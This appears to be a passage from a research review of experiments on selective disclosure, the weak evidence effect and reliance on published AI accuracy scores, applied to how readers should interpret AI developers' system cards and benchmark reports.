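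The reader stated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the urn was the good one. The payment rule rewarded her for giving her honest opinion, while the reporter earned more the higher the reader's estimate. Students kept the same role for 30 rounds but changed partners each round. After every round, both players saw the true urn and all the balls the reporter had drawn. Farina and colleagues analysed only the last 15 rounds, after players had had a chance to learn.

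Reporters behaved much as the theory predicts. When they could show everything, they left about a third of the spaces empty. When they had ten or fifty balls to choose from, they filled at least 95% of the spaces, mostly with high grades. When they could show only one ball, the average grade rose from 2.3 with one ball drawn to 3.6 with ten or fifty drawn, on a scale where an A counts as 4 and an empty space as 1.

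Readers discounted a report when the reporter had more balls to choose from, but not by enough. After a single A, their average guess was 0.82 when the reporter had drawn one ball, which is exactly right, and 0.64 when he had drawn fifty. If every reporter had shown his best ball, the right answer for fifty draws would have been 0.50, so readers lowered their guess by 18 points when they should have lowered it by 32.

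Some reporters did not show their best ball, so comparing guesses with the theoretical answer makes readers look slightly worse than they were. Farina and colleagues also compared each guess with how often the urn had been good when reporters sent the same message. They then estimated how much selection lowered the guesses for reports of the same average grade. With one ball shown, guesses fell by 19 points when the reporter had drawn ten balls and should have fallen by 29. When he had drawn fifty, they fell by 17 and should have fallen by 26. With three balls shown, guesses fell by 25 points for ten draws and 28 for fifty, but should have fallen by 31 and 43. Readers applied 80% of the right discount when shown three balls out of ten, and about 65% in the other three cases.

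The next table shows how far the average guess was above the correct one, in points out of 100.

| Balls shown and drawn | All reports | Every space filled | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 1 of 10 | 11.7 | 11.6 | too few cases |
| 1 of 50 | 10.0 | 10.1 | too few cases |
| 3 of 3 | 5.2 | −3.3 (not significant) | 14.6 |
| 3 of 10 | 5.3 (weakly significant) | 4.7 (not significant) | too few cases |
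| 3 of 50 | 12.1 | 11.3 | too few cases |

Readers were too optimistic on average in every version. They were fairly accurate when the reporter showed every ball he had drawn, but they overestimated by 10 to 15 points when he showed nothing and by 5 to 12 when he showed selected balls. These two errors were similar in size, and only one comparison between them was statistically significant. But selection misled readers more overall because they encountered it more often. Reporters who had drawn one ball showed nothing about a third of the time, while nearly every report from ten or fifty balls was selective.

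Farina and colleagues can explain both errors by assuming that some readers are naive and the rest reason correctly. A naive reader takes selected balls at face value and concludes nothing from silence. If so, the average discount would describe hardly anyone. For example, the average guess of 0.64 after an A from fifty draws could come from 44% of readers staying at 0.82 and the other 56% dropping to 0.50. We cannot tell from the averages alone whether this is the case or whether everyone discounts slightly too little.

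### Selection of tests, and selection without a persuader

A reporter can also select evidence before the official test by choosing where to run it. Degan, Li and Xie (2023) studied this in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, using a simplified version of a model by Di Tillio and colleagues. A researcher wants an evaluator to approve a project that will run at two sites. At each site, the project is equally likely to succeed or fail. The researcher secretly learns what would happen at one site, then decides where to run the official test. His best strategy is to test at that site if the project would succeed there, and at the other site if it would fail.

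If he chose the site at random, a success would mean that the project works at 75% of sites on average, compared with 67% if he chose strategically. The discount for a success is therefore small, but the discount for a failure is larger. After a failure at a random site, the project still has an even chance of working at the other site, for an average of 25%, while a failure at a site he chose strategically means that it fails at both.

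In the experiment, some evaluators faced a human researcher and others a robot, and the researcher did not always have private information. The human researchers manipulated the choice of site as predicted. Evaluators mostly responded in the right direction but too weakly. They sometimes gained from the manipulation, as the theory predicts, because failures had become so informative. Researchers did better than predicted in some cases where the evaluator's suspicion should have hurt them.

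Di Tillio and colleagues mention a real case of this kind, the trials of Opower, an American energy-saving programme. Results from the first ten sites substantially overstated the programme's average effect at the next 101. An AI developer could do something similar by privately testing a model on several benchmarks before choosing which one to ask an outside evaluator to run.

People also neglect selection when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Benjamin Enke asked participants to estimate an unknown number from a set of signals. A computer chose which signals to show them based on whether the signals agreed with the participant's first guess. To answer correctly, participants had to account for the signals they could not see, but a substantial share averaged only the ones they saw. For many of them, the missing signals apparently never came to mind,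 and the mistake was more common when the problem was harder to compute. Distrusting the reporter's motives would not help a reader who makes this mistake, because she isn't thinking about the missing results.

### Do readers overrate moderate results more than strong ones?

Readers should discount a B that is the best of ten balls much more than an A, so they could easily overrate the B by more. Farina and colleagues found some evidence of this when they estimated how readers' excess optimism varied with a report's average grade, controlling for the number of balls drawn. Each additional grade point reduced excess optimism by 4.1 points when the reporter could show one ball, and by 6.3 when he could show three. Taken literally, the estimates imply that readers who saw the best of ten balls guessed about 10 points too high after an A, 14 after a B and 18 after a C.

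But these estimates are weak evidence of how readers treat a B they know is the best of ten. They rest on the assumption that a grade has the same effect whether the reporter drew one ball, ten or fifty. Much of the information about lower grades comes from the single-draw version, where the reporter had no choice of ball, because reporters with ten or fifty balls nearly always had an A to show. The same method puts the correct belief after a B from ten draws at about 32 out of 100, but in theory it should be below 1 if all reporters show their best ball. Readers may therefore have overrated such a B by far more than 14 points.

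Empty reports also affect the estimates, because Farina and colleagues counted a missing ball as a D. In the version with a single draw, 168 of 495 reports were empty, and readers overestimated these by twice as much as reports that showed a ball. Some of the apparent overestimation of weak results therefore comes from empty reports. When there are three balls, very different reports can also have the same average grade. Three Bs have the same average as two As and a D, but a reader who knows that the balls shown are the best three of ten should interpret the two reports differently.

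Careless guessing could produce the same pattern. When the correct answer is close to 0, random errors are nearly always upward, so readers will look too optimistic about weak reports even if they understand selection perfectly. Jin and colleagues suspected a similar effect at the other end of the scale, where some readers guessed less than 5 after the reporter had revealed a 5.

The regression is therefore consistent with readers overrating moderate results more than strong ones, but it does not establish that they do. A better test would compare guesses after an A and after a B separately for each number of draws. It would also show whether readers become less confident in the good urn after a B than they were at the start, which an average error cannot show.

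### Reporters who avoid misleading

Not every reporter showed the best balls available. Farina and colleagues sorted reporters into three groups by comparing the grades they showed with the best they could have shown. The largest group usually showed their best balls whichever urn they had. A smaller group did so only when the urn was good. When it was bad, they held back high grades and often showed their worst balls. The researchers call this group deception-averse, because showing the best balls from a bad urn would have given the wrong impression even though the balls were genuine.

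Scrupulous students made up 18% of reporters in the version with one ball drawn and one shown, 9% with three balls shown out of ten, and 17% with three out of fifty. Each percentage represents only three to six students, though similar groups appeared in all six versions. With three balls shown out of ten, the scrupulous students earned an average of 32 points a round, compared with 60 for the most selective group.

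The reporters' behaviour made the reports much more informative than the theory predicts. When a reporter shows one ball out of fifty, the theory predicts a correlation of only 0.06 between the true urn and an ideal reader's guess. Given what reporters actually did, an ideal reader would have achieved 0.38. A reader who assumed that all reporters were as selective as possible would have discounted an A too much. Actual readers were too optimistic on average, and they also missed much of the available information, achieving a correlation of only 0.23.

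The same problem appeared when the reporter could show three balls. As the number of draws rose from three to ten, the correlation for an ideal reader rose from 0.73 to 0.82, because selection can make a report more informative, but the correlation for actual readers rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. With fifty draws, the correlation would have been 0.39 for an ideal reader and was 0.15 for actual readers.

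An AI company may be less likely than a student to give up money to avoid giving a misleading impression, because many people decide what it publishes and its rivals are publishing too. But it has a reputation to protect, which the anonymous students did not. We can't infer from the experiment how common deception aversion is among developers.

### A simulated disclosure rule

Farina and colleagues simulated the obvious remedy for concealment, compulsory disclosure, in the version of the game where the reporter draws one ball and can show it or stay silent. They modelled the three groups of reporters in the proportions they had observed, and drew readers' guesses at random around the averages from the experiment. Without the rule, the simulated correlation between the urn and the reader's guess was 0.32, close to the 0.31 in the experiment.

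They then made every reporter show his ball. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if readers responded to each ball as before. It rose to 0.34 if their average response to each ball also became correct, on the assumption that fair evidence is easier to interpret.

The rule has so little effect partly because, while it stops reporters with the bad urn from hiding a D, it also forces deception-averse reporters to show an A that they would have withheld for fear of misleading the reader. For an ideal reader, the rule would lower the correlation from 0.46 to 0.44. The simulation also leaves the random variation in readers' guesses unchanged, so much of their error remains even when they are right on average.

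If AI developers are less averse to deception than the students were and conceal results more consistently, a rule against concealment should help readers more than the simulation suggests. But the rule would make little difference where developers have far more results than space to report them. In the versions of the game with ten or fifty balls, reporters already filled nearly every space, and the problem was which balls they chose.

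Requiring reporters to show more balls should reduce selection. When reporters had ten balls, raising the number shown from one to three increased the readers' correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. When they had fifty, the correlation was 0.23 with one ball shown and 0.15 with three. That difference is not statistically significant, but it does not support Farina and colleagues' claim that showing more always benefits readers. Three balls out of fifty may still be too few to limit selection.

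### How far the results apply to AI reports

The laboratory readers were mostly students, with a few dollars at stake. Someone who reads system cards for a living has more experience and more reason to be careful. But people outside the laboratory can also be too trusting. Films that studios withhold from critics until release tend to be worse than others, and a study cited by Jin and colleagues suggests that filmgoers did not fully allow for this.

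The experiments used neutral urns and secret numbers, which removed everything else that people might use to judge a report. The students had no opinion of the reporter, and the instructions told them what he wanted. Readers who already distrust an AI company may discount its report more than the students did, while those who admire it may discount less. Readers may also fail to notice that a low score is the favourable one on a test of dangerous abilities. We can't tell from these experiments which of these effects is strongest.

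The students in the urn game also knew how many balls the reporter had drawn. Readers of a system card usually have to estimate the number of attempts, and a wrong estimate can make their discount too small or too large even if the rest of their reasoning is sound.

Uncertainty about the number of tests can also hurt the reporter. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a reporter who privately knows how many extra tests he can run. If readers are unsure enough of this number, and he would be tempted to test again and report selectively after running his ideal test, he cannot do as well as he would if he could commit in advance to a testing plan and to reporting its results. This result is theoretical, and the experiments above did not test it.

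Feedback is probably the most important difference. The readers of secret numbers stopped overestimating once they learned the truth after every round, and Farina and Leccese note that such errors also tended to disappear as players learned in two older experiments. In the urn game, readers saw every ball the reporter had drawn in each round, yet they still discounted too little after 15 rounds. One possible reason is that this feedback made mistakes harder to recognize. A reader who guesses 3 when the hidden number is 1 is plainly wrong, but an answer of 0.64 after an A doesn't look obviously wrong whichever urn the ball came from.

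AI results resemble the urns in that a good score can come from a strong or a weak model. People who read system cards seldom see the results the developer left out. An outside rerun of a public benchmark may eventually correct their impression of the model, but by then the developer may have released another one.

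## When mildly favourable evidence lowers belief

The students in the urn game trusted selected evidence too much. But psychologists have found that some people believe a claim less after hearing mildly favourable evidence for it, a pattern called the weak evidence effect. If people read system cards this way, a developer that publishes a modest result may do worse than one that publishes nothing. None of the experiments described here were about AI.

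### The election study

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported the effect in a 2011 paper, "When Good Evidence Goes Bad". The psychologist Tania Lombrozo described one of their experiments in *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?*, a 2013 essay published by New Hampshire Public Radio. Participants estimated how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives in the 2010 midterm elections. Some first read that a Republican candidate in a close Colorado race had been endorsed by the state's largest newspaper. People in a separate group agreed that this fact favoured a Republican win. Yet participants who read it rated the chance of a win at 56.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.8 for those who didn't.

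Mildly favourable evidence also lowered belief on other topics. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* (Fang and Li, 2025) reproduces a question about whether Afghanistan would have a stable government in five years. People thought this less likely after reading that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops.

Two of the five experiments involved real money, according to Brown University (2011), where the researchers worked. Participants chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $30 if the predicted event happened. The gamble had the higher expected payout for anyone who put the chance above one in three. Participants who had seen weak supporting evidence gambled less often, both on the election and on whether milk would spoil in a fridge that had lost power for 30 minutes. The effect is therefore not just a result of how people use rating scales.

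### One cause crowds out the others

Fernbach and colleagues suggest this happens because people focus on the cause they have just read about and neglect others. When nobody mentions a cause, people come up with their own reasons to expect the outcome, and these are probably stronger than a newspaper endorsement.

Suppose a voter thinks the Republicans would have a 60% chance of winning without the endorsement, and that the endorsement alone would produce a win 10% of the time. If the causes work independently, the right estimate with the endorsement is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9), or 64%. But if thinking about the endorsement makes her underrate the other causes, putting them at 50%, she will answer 1 − (0.5 × 0.9), or 55%. Her estimate is then below 60%, even though she treated the endorsement as favourable evidence.

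*Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* describes experiments that support this account. Participants learned what caused the features of invented categories, such as a type of star. In the first experiment, they had a diagram of the causes in front of them and knew how strong each cause was, yet they gave too little weight to alternative causes when predicting an effect, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Their answers were nearly correct when the researchers told them whether each alternative cause was present or absent.

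If this explanation is right, the reporter's motives don't matter. Nobody in the fridge question was trying to persuade anyone that the milk would spoil. Sloman suggested that a politician could exploit the effect by dwelling on an opponent's weakest argument.

### What a persuader's weak evidence gives away

The drop in belief may also be a sensible response to how people choose what to report. One commenter in an online discussion of the 2011 paper, *weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, called the paper wrong for this reason, citing Yudkowsky's essay on filtered evidence.

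Faint praise is a familiar example. If a referee writes only that a job candidate has great taste in ties, the employer will probably think less of the candidate. Lombrozo describes a 2013 paper by Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn, who found that people do react this way and argued that they are right to. A referee who knew the candidate well would have mentioned any competence he had. The inference fails if the referee barely knew him.

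*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021; published in *Open Mind*, 2022) applies the same reasoning to persuasion. A reader who expects a persuader to show their strongest evidence will take a weak item as a sign that they have nothing stronger. In theory, this is why a B that is the best of ten balls should count against the good urn. Barnett and colleagues asked whether people make this inference, and whether only those who expect the strongest evidence do.

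Their model gives each item the reporter could show a score, or utility:

*U* = ln *P*(*w* | *u*) + β × ln *P*(*g* | *u*)

Here *u* is the item, *w* is the truth, and *g* is the conclusion the reporter wants the reader to reach. *P* stands for the beliefs of an imaginary reader who takes everything at face value. The first term is higher when the item leads that reader towards the truth, and the second is higher when it leads her towards the reporter's preferred conclusion. The persuasion weight, β, sets how much the second term counts. A reporter with a β of 0 only wants to inform. As β grows, he becomes more likely to show whichever item best supports his side.

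The reader works backwards from the item shown to what is probably true.

### The Stick Contest

To test this, Barnett and colleagues designed a game in which everyone could see how strong a piece of evidence was. Two contestants see five sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, that a judge cannot see. One contestant earns money if the judge decides the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other if she decides they average less. Each may show her one stick. The judge knows all of this.

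The researchers recruited 804 people online, of whom 723 finished the task and passed the attention checks. Each person went through the game in two phases:

1. The participant saw an example set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which ones each contestant would choose to show, in order of priority.
2. The participant then acted as judge. One contestant showed a stick, and the participant moved a slider from 0 (the average is definitely shorter than 5 inches) to 100 (definitely longer).

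If the contestant arguing for "longer" went first, the stick was 6, 7, 8 or 9 inches long. If the other contestant went first, it was 4, 3, 2 or 1. A 6-inch stick is weak evidence for "longer", and a 4-inch stick is equally weak evidence for "shorter". For simplicity, the results below are described as if the first contestant had always argued for "longer".

In the first phase, 485 people (67%) expected the contestants to show their strongest stick first. After seeing weak evidence, this group's average belief in the contestant's claim fell to 34.7, well below the neutral point of 50. The other 238 people (33%) expected a less extreme stick, and their average after weak evidence was 50.1. Some of them said a contestant might avoid the longest stick to seem less biased or to gain the judge's trust.

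We can work out what a judge should have believed. The calculation assumes that all lengths from 1 to 9 inches are equally likely.

| Stick shown | Right belief if the contestant picked it at random | Right belief if it is certainly his longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 58 | 4 |
| 7 inches | 66 | 29 |
| 8 inches | 73 | 59 |
| 9 inches | 80 | 80 |

A 6-inch stick that is the longest of the five is strong evidence against "longer", because the other four would have to average more than 4.75 inches without any exceeding 6. A longest stick of about 7.7 inches would leave the judge's belief unchanged. A 9-inch stick needs no discount, because the judge already knew that none could be longer.

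The 33% who expected weaker evidence also discounted the evidence somewhat. A judge who thought the contestant had picked a 6-inch stick at random should have answered 58, but this group answered 50, so the weak evidence neither persuaded them nor backfired.

### How strong is the support for the suspicion account?

The 15-point difference between the two groups is the best evidence that expectations about the reporter matter, but it is a correlation. People who expected the strongest stick may have differed in other ways, such as paying more attention. To check this, Barnett and colleagues compared each person's verdict with their estimate of the average length and their guesses about the hidden sticks. The answers were consistent for 89% of those who expected the strongest stick and 86% of the others, and the main result was almost the same among the consistent participants alone. As the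 researchers acknowledge, a more convincing experiment would give people different experiences of what contestants tend to show and then compare their judgments.

They also compared their model with two simpler ones that ignore the reporter's motives. In one, people adjust their belief up or down from neutral according to the strength of the evidence. In the other, which Craig McKenzie and colleagues proposed in 2002, people treat favourable evidence as unfavourable if it falls short of a minimum standard. Each model's score falls as its predictions become more accurate and rises with its complexity, so lower scores are better.

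| Model | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment from neutral | 57.7 | 9.9 |
| Minimum standard | −13.3 | 9.6 |
| Persuasive reporter, same for everyone | −13.3 | 9.5 |
| Persuasive reporter, using each person's answers from the first phase | −16.4 | 9.1 |

The model that adjusts from neutral clearly fails, since it can't explain why favourable evidence would lower belief. But the minimum-standard model does exactly as well as the basic version of Barnett and colleagues' own model. Theirs scores higher only when it uses what people said in the first phase, and then by about three points. The standard errors apply to the individual scores and not to the difference between them, so we can't use them to judge how secure that lead is. The researchers also did not test a minimum-standard model that used the first-phase answers, though someone who expects a 9-inch stick might simply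 set a higher standard. They accept that the two approaches could be combined.

The size of the backfire is also uncertain, because the winning model fits the data only with an adjustment that lowers everyone's answers by about 11 points, which allows for bias in how people use the slider. If the adjustment does reflect that bias, the suspicious group's real belief after weak evidence was closer to 46 than to 35. The adjustment accounts for most of that group's drop below 50, but it can't explain the gap between the two groups because it is the same for both.

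The fitted persuasion weight was 2.26, which is fairly low. With that weight, a contestant holding both a 9-inch and a 6-inch stick would be only about twice as likely to show the longer one as the shorter one. The suspicious judges had said he would show the longest first, but their judgments suggest they only partly relied on that expectation.

### Replications and related effects

The 723 participants were a preregistered replication sample. The same team had first run the experiment in 2020 with 708 people and found similar results. Among the 60% of that earlier sample who expected the strongest stick, belief fell to 37.5 after a 6-inch stick, while the others showed no backfire. Neither the Stick Contest nor the election study seems to have a published independent replication.

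In *The lady doth protest too much!* (2026), Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh studied a different kind of suspicion, which people feel when someone gives more reasons than necessary. They showed 60 people text-message conversations in which one friend tells another about something she has done, giving either no reasons or four good ones. Some of the actions were trivial, such as ordering a takeaway, and others were important, such as moving to a new flat.

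When the friend gave four reasons for something trivial, participants inferred that she had expected disapproval. But they thought the reasons would neither raise nor lower the listener's opinion of the action. For important decisions, they expected the reasons to raise it. The researchers deliberately used strong reasons to avoid the weak evidence effect, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the Stick Contest. It does suggest that good evidence can fail to persuade when it is part of a long defence of something nobody had questioned.

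The dilution effect is easy to confuse with the weak evidence effect, in which a single weak favourable item is enough to lower belief. In the dilution effect, as *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* explains, adding weak favourable evidence to very strong favourable evidence can lower the belief that the strong evidence had raised, apparently because people average the items when they should add them up. A system card that follows one excellent safety result with several mediocre ones could be less convincing for this reason, even if its readers don't suspect selective reporting.

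### Can readers be too trusting and still believe less?

A reader's belief can fall after she sees a report and still be too high. This explains much of the apparent conflict between these findings and the laboratory games, in which readers were too trusting. The economists who ran the games compared people's beliefs with the correct answer, while the psychologists compared them with what people believed before seeing the evidence, or with the beliefs of people who never saw it.

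This happened in the secret-number game, where silence made readers more pessimistic, but not pessimistic enough.

The suspicious judges in the Stick Contest may be another case. If they were certain that the contestant had shown his longest stick, the right answer was 4, so 34.7 was far too high. But they said only which stick they expected him to show, not how sure they were. A judge who thought the contestant was equally likely to show his longest stick or a random one should have answered 35. There were no real contestants whose behaviour could show which belief was right, so we cannot say whether these judges were too trusting.

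A partial discount is also most likely to push belief below its starting point when the evidence is moderate. A randomly chosen 6-inch stick should raise belief by only 8 points, from 50 to 58. If the stick is certainly the longest, the right discount is 54 points. A judge who applies 15% of that discount returns to 50, and any more takes her below it. For a B that is the best of ten balls, 10% of the right discount is enough to return belief to its starting point. With stronger evidence, such as an A from fifty draws, the full discount would only bring a reader back to 50, so the students, who discounted too little, remained above it.

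Readers who always apply about half of the right discount would therefore trust every selected result too much, and moderate results would still lower their belief. Taken literally, the urn game estimates imply that readers' average guess after a B from ten draws was about 46, slightly below their starting guess of 50. Those estimates are too uncertain to count as evidence that belief fell, but they show how both findings could be true.

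A mixture of naive and suspicious readers could also produce both results. The Stick Contest gives some direct support for this, since people's expectations in the first phase predicted how they later judged the evidence. Whether belief falls on average would then depend on the proportion of each kind of reader. If both groups in the Stick Contest were equally likely to see weak evidence, the overall average was about 40, so the suspicious two-thirds of participants were enough to lower average belief.

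How obvious the persuasive motive is probably matters less than one might expect. The Stick Contest made it very obvious, because participants had to think like a contestant before they acted as judge, and Barnett and colleagues do not claim that people reason this way spontaneously. But the instructions in the laboratory games also stated what reporters wanted, and readers in the secret-number game were still too trusting even when they had played the reporter themselves. In the election study, by contrast, belief fell even though no persuader was named. Distrust of the source can have its own effect. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, the same testimony raised belief when it came from a reliable source and appeared to lower it when it came from an unreliable one.

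The election study may have more in common with the experiments that found selection neglect than with the Stick Contest. Enke's participants became too confident because they overlooked the signals they could not see. On Fernbach and colleagues' account, people in the election study became less confident of a Republican win because they overlooked other reasons to expect one. If that account is right, people in both studies relied too much on the evidence they were shown, and the election result does not show that people are suspicious of weak evidence.

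The two explanations differ on who should be able to cause the effect. Suppose a critic of a company quotes the weakest favourable result from its report. If people fixate on whatever they read, belief should fall, which is the assumption behind Sloman's advice to politicians. If they reason about how the result was selected, belief should not fall, because a critic would choose a weak result even when the report contained much stronger ones. An experiment could show everyone the same weak result and vary only whether they believe an advocate, a critic or a coin flip selected it.

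If readers distrust anyone who always shows their best evidence, a reporter may hold some of it back to look impartial. A reader who suspects this has less reason to mark down a moderate result. When Barnett and colleagues extended their model to include such readers, its score improved slightly, from −16.4 to −18.3 (lower is better).

### A hypothetical system card

Suppose a developer's system card for a new model reports one safety test, on which the model refuses 1 percentage point more harmful requests than its predecessor. A reader knows the developer ran five such tests. She thinks each result was equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 points worse and 4 points better, and she wants to know whether the model improved on average.

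This example has the same structure as the Stick Contest, with the 1-point gain in place of the 6-inch stick. If the developer always reports this test, whatever the result, the reader should put the chance of an average improvement at 58%. If she is sure that the developer reported the best of the five results, she should put it at 4%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she should put it at about 35%.

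Real readers would find this much harder. They might not know how many tests the developer ran, or how large a gain was possible. If the old model had already refused 99% of the requests, a gain of 1 point would produce a perfect score, and readers would be wrong to treat it as a modest result.

The developer's best remedy depends on why the reader lost confidence. If the small gain has made her forget the model's other safeguards, the developer can list them next to the result. If she suspects that the other four tests went worse, the developer will have to publish those results.

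## Experiments in which people act on published AI scores

Some researchers have told people how accurate an AI system is, or withheld the figure, and recorded whether they rely on the system. In almost all of these studies, the experimenters decided what to disclose, so the results show how people use a published score, but less about how they allow for the fact that somebody chose to publish it.

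### A market with bad AI systems in it

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of someone choosing an AI product. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 yes-or-no decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they learned immediately whether the answer was right. Ten new systems then replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

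Some of the systems were lemons, the economists' term for bad products that buyers cannot tell from good ones. A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. Every lemon had poor training data, but a third still had a high accuracy score, like a model that does well on a benchmark and then fails in use. The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group.

The groups also differed in what they could see. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they could also see each system's accuracy score, which was about 65% or about 90%. Combining these two conditions with the three pools gave six groups of 50 people. A seventh group of 30 had full disclosure, which added the quality of each system's training data and so showed for certain which systems were good. This group had nine lemons in its pool and served as a benchmark.

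Participants received £2.50 plus 10p for each correct decision, and earned £4.40 on average for about 25 minutes' work. Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier research that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. To earn as much as possible, a participant should therefore delegate whenever the chosen system was more than 55% likely to be right.

Four good systems and two lemons in the six-lemon pool have a score of 90%. By Bayes' rule, a system with that score is good with probability 2/3, so it will be right (2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 15%), or 65%, of the time. The same calculation for the other pools gives the figures below. The payoffs printed in the paper differ slightly from those implied by its stated accuracy rates, but the best choice is the same in every case.

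| | 3 lemons | 6 lemons | 9 lemons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good systems, all scoring 90% | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Lemons scoring 90% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lemons scoring 65% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that a random system is right | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Chance that a system scoring 90% is right | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Decisions delegated, with and without scores combined | 60% | 48% | 33% |

Taken at face value, a score of 90% means the system will be right 90% of the time. How much readers should discount that score depends on how many lemons, or low-quality systems, are on the market. The right discount is 9 points with three lemons, 25 with six and 56 with nine.

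### What the accuracy scores changed

The scores helped people avoid lemons. Without scores, the share of delegated decisions that went to lemons was close to the share of lemons in the pool, as we would expect if people chose blindly. With scores, that share was significantly lower in all three pools. Participants with scores also made more correct decisions than those without, by about 1.2 in every ten when there were three lemons and 0.8 when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was about 0.3 and not statistically significant.

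The scores also offset much of the loss from having more lemons in the market. Compared with people who faced three lemons and saw no scores, people who faced six lemons earned 39 fewer coins per task without scores but only 14 fewer with scores. A correct decision was worth 30 coins.

But the scores did not make people delegate more often. This was clearest with six lemons, where participants without scores should never have delegated and those with scores should always have delegated to a system scoring 90%. The two groups delegated at about the same rate. Participants used the scores to choose between AI systems, but apparently not to decide whether to use one.

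Participants delegated less when lemons were more common, but the drop was far too small. With three lemons, they should have delegated every decision, with or without scores, but they delegated 60%. With nine, they should have delegated none unless they had full disclosure, but they still delegated a third. If delegation reflects belief, people were too suspicious with three lemons and too trusting with nine.

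Participants' estimates of the number of lemons, which Erlei and colleagues asked for twice in each task, followed the same pattern. Participants guessed too high when there were three lemons and too low when there were six or nine, and their guesses did not improve significantly over time. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether participants who saw scores were also told the number of lemons. They could have worked it out from the scores, because they knew that a third of lemons score well. For example, six low scores in a pool of ten imply nine lemons. They would have had to hover the mouse over every system and then account for lemons that looked like good systems, much as a reader of system cards has to account for results she cannot see.

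Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less effectively as lemons became more common. They report that the share of delegated decisions going to lemons was about right with three lemons, 15 percentage points too high with six and 55 points too high with nine. The last figure is hard to accept because, with nine lemons, even a participant who chose only systems scoring 90% would have picked a lemon 75% of the time, so the excess could not have been more than 25 points. Much of the decline occurred because the scores are less informative when most of the high scorers are lemons.

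### Reluctance when nothing was hidden

In every round, the group with full disclosure could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Always delegating would have earned them about 810 coins on average. They earned 147 fewer, a loss reported in the paper as around 20%. These figures imply that they were right on only about half of the decisions they made themselves.

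Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI for reasons that a score cannot address. The experiment did not separate these explanations. Risk aversion is another possible explanation, but participants' self-reported willingness to take risks did not predict how often they delegated. Participants who were more enthusiastic about technology delegated less.

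The full-disclosure group relied on the model less than its score warranted, even though nobody was hiding results from them. If a developer publishes a score of 90% and customers behave as if the model were right 70% of the time, some or all of the gap may therefore reflect ordinary reluctance to rely on AI, not suspicion that the developer is hiding worse results. An experiment on selective reporting needs a comparison group that sees the same score without any selection, so that the researchers can subtract this reluctance.

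People also made limited use of an AI's answers in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the answers of an AI that, according to the researchers, had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If the AI was equally accurate on these questions, copying its answers would have raised their accuracy about three times as much. Explanations of the AI's answers did not raise accuracy further. The study probably had only about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics.

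How much people's judgments differ from an AI's can also depend on what the AI concludes. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw an AI's verdict on whether someone was lying, then made their own judgment. When a highly accurate AI was very confident that the person was lying, participants' judgments differed from its verdict by 26 points on average. When it was equally confident that the person was truthful, they differed by 15. The AI was equally accurate in both cases, so doubts about its track record cannot explain the difference.

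Delegation therefore reflects belief, but imperfectly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that people who believed more strongly that an AI would be correct were much more likely to delegate to it. The link was strongest for a grammar task and weakest for questions about images, where people delegated most decisions anyway.

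### Why the accuracy scores were not selective reports

The main limit of the lemon experiment is that no seller chose what to show. The experimenters displayed every system's accuracy, even when it was poor, and withheld every system's data quality, even when it was good, so participants could infer nothing about a system from a missing label. The experiment therefore tests how people cope with incomplete information rather than selective reporting. In the urn game, by contrast, Farina and colleagues let the reporter pick the evidence.

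Buyers should trust the same label much less under slightly different rules. Suppose each seller could choose one label to display, and buyers knew that every lemon has poor training data. Sellers of good systems would display their data quality, because no lemon could match it. If a seller displayed an accuracy of 90% instead, buyers should infer that he had nothing better to show and expect his system to be right only 15% of the time. In the actual experiment, with three lemons in the pool, buyers who saw the same label should have expected the system to be right 81% of the time.

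The participants also had an easier task than real customers because they knew how often a lemon gets a high score. Customers have no such figure for published benchmarks. But the market was harsher than a real one, since a lemon was right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions. That is far worse than a coin toss, and few commercial models with good benchmark scores would do that badly. Prices were also fixed, and sellers could not react to what buyers did.

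### When nobody states the accuracy

A model's performance often goes unreported, and an older experiment shows how people may respond when it does. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth in each. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them.

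The guesses came from GPT-4, which had been right on 56% of 132 transcripts, compared with 33% expected by chance. The researchers selected transcripts to create three advisers that were right 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. Only some participants knew their adviser's accuracy.

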